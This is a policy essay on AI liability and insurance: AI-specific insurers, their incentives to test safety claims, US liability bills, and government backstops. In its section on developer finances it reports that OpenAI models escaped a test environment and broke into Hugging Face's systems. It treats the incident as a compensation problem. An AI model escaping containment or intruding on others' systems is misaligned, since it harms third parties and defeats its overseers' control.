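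### What specialist insurers test

A few companies sell policies written for AI. Armilla covers hallucinations and poor performance up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. Either limit would have covered the clinic's whole loss, if the clinic could have afforded the premium. AXA XL sells an addition to its cyber policy that covers companies building or running their own generative models, but not those using someone else's service. This excludes most small deployers, who are least able to inspect what they buy.

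Munich Re's product, on sale since 2018, comes closest to insuring a safety claim. The insurer and the customer agree on an accuracy or error rate for a particular use of an AI system, and the policy pays if actual performance is worse. This gives the insurer a direct reason to find out whether the agreed rate is true. In one case that CSIS describes, Munich Re did its own evaluation of a mortgage-screening tool before insuring the tool's performance.

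This works best for errors that are frequent and easy to count. An insurer could check a claimed rate of 1 error in 1,000 summaries by reviewing about 3,000 summaries, but would need about 300,000 to check the rate that Pieces Technologies advertised. Someone must also keep counting errors after the policy starts. If a summary leaves out an allergy and nobody notices, the insurer will never pay for the error.

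No one yet knows whether customers of these insurers have fewer losses. Several of the products are too new to have much of a claims record, and a simple comparison would mislead because companies that volunteer for testing may already be more careful. A better study would compare applicants that narrowly passed an insurer's test with those that narrowly failed. Basic data are also scarce. The Lloyd's Market Association noted that most answers to its 2025 survey of 144 people in the London insurance market rested on opinion, because insurers collected little information about how their customers used AI.

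### Insurers as inspectors

An insurer has more reason to test a widely used system than any of its customers does. Suppose it sells $5 million of cover to each of 200 clinics that use the same system, and would have to pay all of them in full if the system's safety claim were false. With the same chances as before, a check is worth $30 million to the insurer, compared with at most $60,000 to each clinic. The insurer could therefore justify a $1 million evaluation that no clinic would buy on its own.

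Trout and colleagues similarly argue that firms selling AI audits have too little money at stake in the results, whereas an insurer pays when it misjudges a risk. They want insurers to require realistic performance tests and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, and to repeat the tests as systems change. Test scores would also help insurers set premiums, since past claims are a poor guide to a technology that changes every few months. The lead author works for AIUC, and several others work for insurers or the broker Aon, so some of them would gain from a larger market. Their argument about incentives still holds, but their forecast that policies could reach billions of dollars by 2030 calls for more caution.

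The paper's historical examples are encouraging. American property insurers helped to found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and its mark became a condition of getting insurance. Workplace injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after states began requiring employers to insure their workers and insurers began sending inspectors. But machinery and working practices also improved in that period, so inspections account for only part of the fall.

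Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, but a less encouraging one. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which concluded that cyber insurers largely failed to improve their customers' security. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions and enforced their requirements inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance further attacks. CSIS says insurers failed because they never acquired the tools to see inside their customers' systems. That may be right, but competition could discourage scrutiny even if insurers had better tools, because a customer who dislikes a demanding inspection can buy from an insurer that skips it.

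The 200 clinics share a system, which makes one evaluation worthwhile for the insurer, but they could also all claim at once, and the insurer would then owe $1 billion. Ordinary insurance depends on most customers having no loss in any given year. Three providers supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of AI deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so a single faulty model could affect thousands of policies. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that turned into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

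For that reason, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude some losses for now, such as those caused by failures at the company that supplies the underlying model. This would protect insurers from a ruinous year, but it would also remove much of their reason to test the developer's safety claims. An insurer with that exclusion would still want to know whether a clinic trained its staff and reviewed its summaries, but it would lose no money if the model was less safe than the developer said.

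### When legal protection is cheaper than safety

Insurers save money when fewer people are injured or when injured people find it harder to win compensation. Suppose a clinic's system has a 5 per cent chance of causing $4 million of harm, and patients would win compensation 60 per cent of the time. The insurer expects to pay $120,000. The clinic can spend $40,000 either on testing that prevents 40 per cent of the harm or on legal work, such as better consent forms and records of its decisions, that halves the patients' chance of winning.

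| Clinic spends $40,000 on | Expected harm to patients | Expected insurance payout |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $200,000 | $120,000 |
| Testing | $120,000 | $72,000 |
| Legal protection | $200,000 | $60,000 |

The insurer would prefer the legal work, which does nothing for patients. If the insurer lowered the clinic's premium in return, the clinic would prefer it too. The ranking would reverse if testing prevented more than half of the harm. But legal protection is tempting because the clinic can buy it without access to the developer's model.

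Industry standards could make it harder to tell whether companies are preventing injuries or only reducing payouts. Trout and colleagues want standards to guide companies towards safer practices and to limit insurers' legal risk by settling what counts as reasonable care. A weak standard would still help a clinic in court while preventing few injuries, much like the weak check that satisfies a judge in Shavell's negligence model. To tell a weak standard from a good one, an insurer or regulator would have to record injuries and near misses, including those that never led to a claim, because a fall in payouts alone would not be evidence that the systems had become safer.

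### What a leading developer could pay

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned sale of shares, became public on 26 October. In it, the company warns that its current insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, as quoted by Zeballos-Roig (2026) in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. It adds that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later claims that they hid them, so the warning is not a prediction, but investors have now been told that insurance might not absorb such a loss.

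*Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities. Anthropic's standard terms already promise to cover intellectual property claims against customers without the usual liability cap. If those are the indemnities in question, many copyright lawsuits against customers could cost Anthropic far more than a year of those customers' fees, but the indemnities would not cover a clinic for injuries to its patients.

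Copyright claims have also tested developers' insurance. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors. Its insurance did not cover the full amount, and Semafor reported in October 2025 that some of the money would come from the company's own funds. OpenAI's cover for new AI risks was reportedly up to $300 million, a fifth of that settlement. Both companies have considered setting up their own insurance subsidiaries, but a subsidiary funded by its parent adds no outside money to pay victims.

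Anthropic could pay for the clinic's loss without any insurance. It had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), enough to cover more than 6,000 losses of $20 million. A large developer's liability cap therefore leaves customers with losses that they may be unable to pay, even though the developer easily could.

A catastrophe that bankrupted Anthropic would be different, because suppliers could claim for broken commitments and compete with victims for what was left. By November, the company had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If victims were owed $300 billion and suppliers had valid claims for another $300 billion, for example, $131 billion would pay each group about 22 cents on the dollar.

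Some victims have no contract that settles who pays for their losses. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the matter and had no agreement on who would pay. It asked OpenAI for a full log of what the models had done and $100 million of computing for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS described the case. Deployer liability would not have helped, because no deployer had relied on a safety claim.

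### Public backstops

Governments have repeatedly promised to cover part of a risk that private insurers would not. The United States did so for nuclear accidents in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002. Terrorism cover had collapsed after the September 11 attacks, halting major construction projects and disrupting aviation. Britain helped to create a terrorism reinsurance pool in 1993 after bombings in the City of London. These schemes protect insurers and help to compensate victims. A bailout of an AI developer would instead protect its lenders or shareholders, and a government could set up an insurance scheme without offering a bailout, or the reverse.

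The American backstop for AI losses is still a proposal. CSIS wants Congress to prepare one in stages for catastrophic losses that hit many businesses at once. It warns against copying the nuclear scheme, which covers about 100 reactors in known places under a single regulator, whereas AI models run inside millions of business processes. Officials would first have to decide which of thousands of scattered losses belonged to the same event. Trout and colleagues think that private insurers could, with difficulty, manage a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, but that governments would have to provide most of the cover for anything much larger.

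China has gone further towards public support. In March 2026, four government bodies issued guidelines that made AI a priority for specialised insurance and called for a national system of risk reserves, with pilots in three regions. The state-controlled insurer PICC already sells a policy for generative AI, which covers copyright, the use of people's likenesses and damage to reputation, but not injuries. The guidelines are meant to speed up the adoption of technology and do not commit the state to rescuing AI companies or paying their victims.

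We can only speculate about whether a government would bail out a failing developer, because the precedents come from other industries. Three providers supply most deployments, so a sudden shutdown could disrupt hospitals and banks that had done nothing wrong, which would put pressure on any government to step in. But the service could continue under a new owner while the old shareholders lost everything, as happened on the Indiana Toll Road. A hospital that deployed the AI and expected this kind of rescue would still have to compensate its own patients.

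Insurers with a government backstop still have a reason to check if they keep a large enough first share of the loss. The insurer with 200 clinics stood to lose $1 billion, so a check was worth $30 million to it. If the government paid everything above $300 million, the check would still be worth $9 million, far more than its cost. Metronet's lenders, by contrast, kept only about 5 per cent of the risk on each loan. But an insurer that has excluded failures of the underlying model keeps none of that loss, so it would have no reason to test the model even without a backstop.

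## Proposals to assign AI liability, tested against the concession record

Members of the US Congress have proposed opposite ways to assign the cost of AI harm. One bill would shield developers from many lawsuits, leaving more of the cost with the professionals who use their systems. Another would make developers pay first, with deployers paying only if a developer cannot. Both bills would change how much a deployer stands to lose from a false safety claim, though neither would simply make deployers compensate everyone their systems injure.

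### Shields for developers

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* in June 2025. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for its system's errors when a "learned professional", such as a licensed doctor or lawyer, uses the system to serve a client. In return, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before release. The model card describes the system's training data, evaluation methods, performance and limitations. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the system's behaviour, including those that users cannot normally see. The developer must also warn professionals about known failures. It may withhold trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety.

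According to the bill's findings, uncertainty about liability slows useful adoption of AI, and professionals cannot meet their duty to understand their tools without better information. VentureBeat reported that ordinary malpractice standards would still apply to these professionals. A doctor who relied carelessly on a wrong AI summary could therefore owe the patient compensation.

The main objection is that the shield would also protect careless developers. Suppose a developer carelessly advertises one severe error per 100,000 summaries when the true rate is one per 1,000. It would lose its immunity if it had been reckless or had knowingly misled anyone, but a patient would need the developer's internal records to prove that. The model card must be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, which is a low standard if the whole industry tests poorly. The immunity covers "civil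 liability" in general, so it might block a hospital's claim that the developer had broken a promise about the system's accuracy.

Developers get 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. A hospital could therefore use a new version for a month with documents that describe the old one. As of about April 2026, the bill had no cosponsors and had made no progress since its introduction, according to AIP's tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*.

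Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a narrower liability shield. Governments would license private bodies to certify that developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that opted in would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits over injuries and similar wrongs) when customers misuse their models. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and wants several private bodies to compete on cost, methods and standards.

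Under the shield, the victim of a fraud that a criminal planned with a certified model could not recover the loss from the model's developer. The shield would not cover harm from normal use, such as a model leaving an allergy out of a summary. But developers can do a lot to prevent misuse. Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests and resisting attacks on a model's safeguards among the tasks that only a developer can take primary responsibility for. The shield would remove one reason to do that work, so the certifiers would have to supply another.

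Competition could also reward the certifiers that ask the fewest questions, as it seems to have done among cyber insurers, though Ball includes safeguards against this. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), which assessed a different framework for advanced AI, takes the opposite view of liability shields. It regards liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for a developer's other duties.

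### Making developers pay first

The *AI LEAD Act*, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let injured people sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect. The developer would be liable for such a defect however careful it had been.

The warranty provision bears most directly on safety claims. An express warranty includes "any material, positive statement, affirmation of fact, promise, or description" of the product, so a published error rate would probably count. The patient would have to show only that the system fell short of the claim and that this caused the injury, not that the developer was careless. A claim about a rate would still be hard to disprove, because one missed allergy is consistent with an advertised rate of one error per 100,000. The patient would need data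 on many other patients, which a class action or a state attorney general might get.

The bill would bar developers from using contracts to waive anyone's rights under it, restrict where people may sue, or "unreasonably" limit liability. A cap of one year's fees might fail that test, but courts would have to decide. The bill is also unclear about whether a hospital could sue for its own losses. Its definition of a claimant includes companies, but its enforcement section lets only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general sue.

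A deployer would be liable in its own right if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It would also be liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. It could then seek repayment from that developer, though a claim against an insolvent company is often worth little. If the developer was in court and could pay, the judge would have to dismiss the claim against a deployer that had neither substantially modified nor intentionally misused the system.

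Supporters argue that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, makes this case in a model bill for US states. It argues that the leading developers have "functionally exclusive access" to training data, evaluation results and control mechanisms, and use contracts to push liability onto their customers. In its summary of a stricter model bill, the institute adds that victims cannot prove negligence when only the laboratory has the evidence. The *AI LEAD Act* partly addresses this problem by letting a court infer a defect from the kind of accident that occurred.

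The bill would give deployers less reason to check safety claims, which is the strongest argument against it for anyone who wants them to check. In the second section's example, a check costing $1 million was worth $3 million to a hospital that bore $100 million of harm. If the hospital had to pay only when the developer could not, and put the chance of that at 5 per cent, the check would be worth $150,000. Malpractice claims might raise the figure. The hospital would also have a new reason to examine the developer's finances, much as lenders to a road project examine the builder's.

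The bill would cover lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the harm had occurred earlier. This could compensate people already hurt, but it would come too late to prompt the checks that deployers had skipped. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, a tracking page from about August 2026, still listed the bill as introduced. Both Senate bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. Another draft, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

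### Government evaluators and developer liability

Two Democrats and one Republican in the House released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026, according to a press release that Targeted News Service republished. Sponsors use a discussion draft to seek comments before they formally introduce a bill.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block dangerous ones. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would help a company in Hugging Face's position, which has no deployer to sue, but an omission from a medical summary may not count as an action.

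Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, argues that "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, wants developers to show that they have done the necessary work before their systems are widely used.

Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is delay. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if it became law in January 2027, they would not start until mid-2028. The other risk is a shortage of evaluators, which the Institute for Security and Technology raises about the framework it assessed. Under that framework, a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline for testing it. If an understaffed agency approved models after a brief look, hospitals might rely on its approval and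 do less checking themselves.

### What public buyers can demand

A government can also assign AI risk through its own purchases, without a new law. The European Commission supports model clauses that public bodies can attach to contracts for AI. They require the supplier to manage risks, document the system and cooperate with audits, but leave liability to the main contract. OpenAI's agreement with US federal agencies, described earlier, itself removes the liability cap for injuries or deaths caused by the seller's negligence.

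The EU clauses therefore help a buyer inspect a safety claim, while the federal agreement makes whoever made the claim pay for some of the harm. A public hospital would benefit from both. Supporters can point out that a large buyer has the bargaining power to get terms that a small clinic cannot. The main objection is that the clauses protect only that buyer's contracts, and the supplier will probably charge for the extra risk.

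Inspection rights are also worth little if nobody uses them. London Underground and Metronet's lenders agreed to skip an annual review when Metronet was already behind schedule. A public body that depends on an AI supplier may be just as reluctant to start an audit that could end in a dispute.

### Five questions for each proposal

The concession record suggests five questions to ask about any rule that assigns a loss. The first four are about the party that pays, and the fifth is about whoever made the safety claim.

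| Proposal | Who pays | Controls the risk | Can inspect the claim | Can afford the loss | Can pass it on | Claim's author loses if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Professionals and their employers | Partly | Through published documents | Often not | To an insurer that covers AI | Rarely |
| AI LEAD Act | Developer, or deployer if the developer cannot pay | Mostly | Yes, if it is the developer | Large developers, usually | Through higher fees | Yes |
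| SAFE AI Act draft | Developer | Mostly | Yes | Large developers, usually | Through higher fees | Yes, for unintended actions |
| Private certification | Whoever misuses the system | Own conduct only | Rarely | Often not | Rarely | Not for misuse |
| OpenAI's federal agreement | Developer, for injuries its negligence causes | Mostly | Yes | Usually | Through higher fees | If it was negligent |

Construction risk was easier to transfer than traffic risk because builders could control it. Judged by who controls the risk, the AI LEAD Act divides responsibility sensibly, since the developer pays for harm caused by the design and the deployer pays for harm caused by its own changes or deliberate misuse. But the Act does not cover a hospital that uses a system as intended and never trains its staff to spot errors, so only malpractice law would apply. The RISE Act would leave a doctor liable both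 for an error that originated in the model's training and for failing to notice it, although the doctor could have prevented only the failure to notice.

The RISE Act does more to help deployers inspect a claim. If the model card explains how the developer measured the model's error rate, a hospital can repeat the test on its own records. But Clem7's investors could have learned more from the forecaster's earlier work, which suggests that a hospital might also need the developer's earlier evaluations. The act does not clearly require a developer to publish earlier, less flattering results. Government evaluators or outside ones such as METR might see them, but a hospital would not.

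Clem7's forecaster had too few assets to cover the loss, but a large AI developer is much better able to pay. The failure of lawsuits to recover investors' full losses is therefore a poor reason to reject developer liability for ordinary errors. A similar shortfall is more of a concern after a catastrophe, or when a small company builds a medical product on someone else's model.

Shielding developers from liability could make a large hospital check safety claims more carefully if the hospital then had to pay the developer's share of the harm, as it can under an indemnity. A small clinic that couldn't pay would have no more reason to check than before, and its patients would lose their claim against the developer, the only company that could have paid them. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, warn that strict liability for deployers could discourage the use of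 AI agents if deployers had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. AI exclusions in ordinary insurance make that warning more plausible.

Metronet's lenders could pass most of a loss to the public, whereas an AI developer would have to raise its fees to pass on a loss. Higher fees need not weaken the developer's incentive to be safe. If its system causes $5 million of expected harm a year and a rival's causes $2 million, it must charge $3 million more to cover its liability, so it can still gain by making its system safer. An indemnity from the deployer weakens that incentive more, because the developer's costs then no longer depend on how safe its system is. The *AI LEAD Act* bans unreasonable limits on liability but does not mention indemnities from deployers. Colorado expressly voids some indemnities for discrimination.

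Making whoever issued a claim pay has a mixed record. The Clem7 settlements were large but slow, and some forecasters left the business. AI developers could respond by forbidding medical use or publishing vaguer claims, since liability for every positive statement gives them a reason to make fewer. Norway's accurate toll-road forecasts suggest the alternative of putting an organisation with little reason to exaggerate in charge of the claims.

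Developers also face some risk from existing law. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards and had misled the public about safety. The RISE Act would not block a state claim based on fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI harm often falls first on outsiders, whereas lenders to a toll road lose their own money. This strengthens the case for liability, because a deployer may otherwise have no financial reason to protect outsiders. It also means liability is likely to work less well than a lender's exposure to loss. If patients notice only one missed allergy in five, a hospital will expect to pay for at most a fifth of the harm, so the check in the example will be worth no more than $600,000 to it.

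Unlike a traffic forecast, which concerns one road, a safety claim may concern a model that thousands of businesses use. One fault could injure people in many places and bankrupt many small deployers at once. Governments might then feel obliged to rescue the hospitals among them, as Mexico rescued its banks. But shared use also lets deployers combine their evidence. If 200 hospitals each tested the same version on 500 suitable records and none found a severe error, they could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of severe errors was below about 3 per 100,000 records. Liability does not make hospitals share their results, though, and fear of lawsuits may discourage sharing.

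Frequent updates make each check less valuable. Lenders to a road check the forecast once, before decades of operation, but a hospital's check of an AI system covers only the version tested. Suppose that each new version has a 5 per cent chance of carrying a false claim that would cause $100 million of harm a year if undetected, and that a check costs $1 million and catches 60 per cent of such claims. The check is worth $3 million to a fully liable hospital if the version stays in use for a year, but only $750,000, less than it costs, if the developer replaces the version after three months. Repeating the same test on the next version should be much cheaper, so hospitals that keep their test records can partly overcome this problem.

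The best reason to expect more from liability in AI than in concessions is that deployers can stop using a system. Clem7's lenders could not take the tunnel back, but a hospital can return to summaries written by staff. If it found the fault after one month, the harm would be about $8 million instead of $100 million. Monitoring that always caught a false claim within a month would save the hospital about $4.6 million on average, more than the check before purchase would. A government also has less reason to rescue a deployer if patients can do without its system.

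This advantage disappears if the hospital no longer has anyone who can do the work by hand, or if thousands of deployers try to switch to the same alternative at once. It is also weaker for businesses with few assets. A clinic that has $2 million in assets and causes $20 million of harm a year will owe more than it owns after about five weeks, and from then on liability gives it no further financial reason to stop.

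AI purchases are usually smaller than infrastructure investments. A bank that lends $300 million to a road can afford a million-dollar study, while a clinic paying $50,000 a year for software cannot. Professional investors still relied on bad forecasts for projects worth billions, so clinics probably would not do better alone. However, a clinic does not have to outbid rivals with an optimistic forecast, which was one of the pressures that misled toll road investors.

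No concession study measured what happens when a company must compensate injured outsiders, so the record is more useful for identifying ways liability could fail than for estimating how much checking it would produce.

### Combinations and what they would cost

A specific warranty would give whoever makes a safety claim a financial stake in its accuracy, without requiring the deployer to prove carelessness. Suppose a developer promises no more than one severe error per 1,000 summaries and agrees to pay if reviewers find seven or more in a random sample of 3,000. If the true rate is exactly one per 1,000, the developer will still have to pay about 3 per cent of the time, by chance. If the true rate is three per 1,000, it will have to pay about 79 per cent of the time. Checking all 3,000 summaries against patients' full records would cost $60,000, at $20 per summary.

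The developer would also charge for accepting the risk, as builders do when they agree to a fixed price. It might insist on a generous error limit or cover only a few uses. A law could reduce the temptation to say less by requiring the documents described in the RISE Act and, as in the AI LEAD Act, making the developer liable for any false factual claims in them. Developers would then write the documents more cautiously for legal reasons, and perhaps fewer would be willing to serve doctors and lawyers.

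Shared liability that no contract can waive would give both companies a reason to care about safety. In the running example, the check is worthwhile for the deployer only if it could lose about a third of the $100 million, so the developer could bear up to two-thirds and the deployer would still have reason to check. The developer would raise its fees to cover its share, but the deployer's expected compensation payments would fall by a similar amount. The net added costs would be lawsuits over who was at fault and insurance for two companies instead of one.

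That arrangement works only if both companies have the money, which is the reason to demand proof of funds. A clinic with $2 million in assets would need another $18 million of insurance to cover a $20 million loss. With a 5 per cent chance of that loss, a fair premium would be $900,000 a year, or 18 times what the clinic pays for the system. If a test removed 60 per cent of the risk, the premium would still be $360,000. Requiring this of every clinic would drive most of them out of the market. That may be the right result for a system this dangerous, but for safer ones, requiring large developers to show that they could pay would be cheaper.

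Inspection rights would address the deployer's lack of information. If 200 clinics shared a $1 million evaluation, each would pay $5,000. The developer would also have to pay to protect its secrets and support the evaluators. Australian reviewers who checked only methods missed the important errors, so evaluators should also examine assumptions and unpublished results.

A White House body has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. An auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract has much the same conflict of interest as a technical adviser on a road project whose fee depends on the loan. Deployers could avoid this conflict by paying into a common fund that chose the evaluator, but they would need a way to stop others using the results without contributing. An insurer that covered many deployers could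 solve that problem by funding the evaluations from its premiums, provided its policies did not exclude failures of the underlying model.
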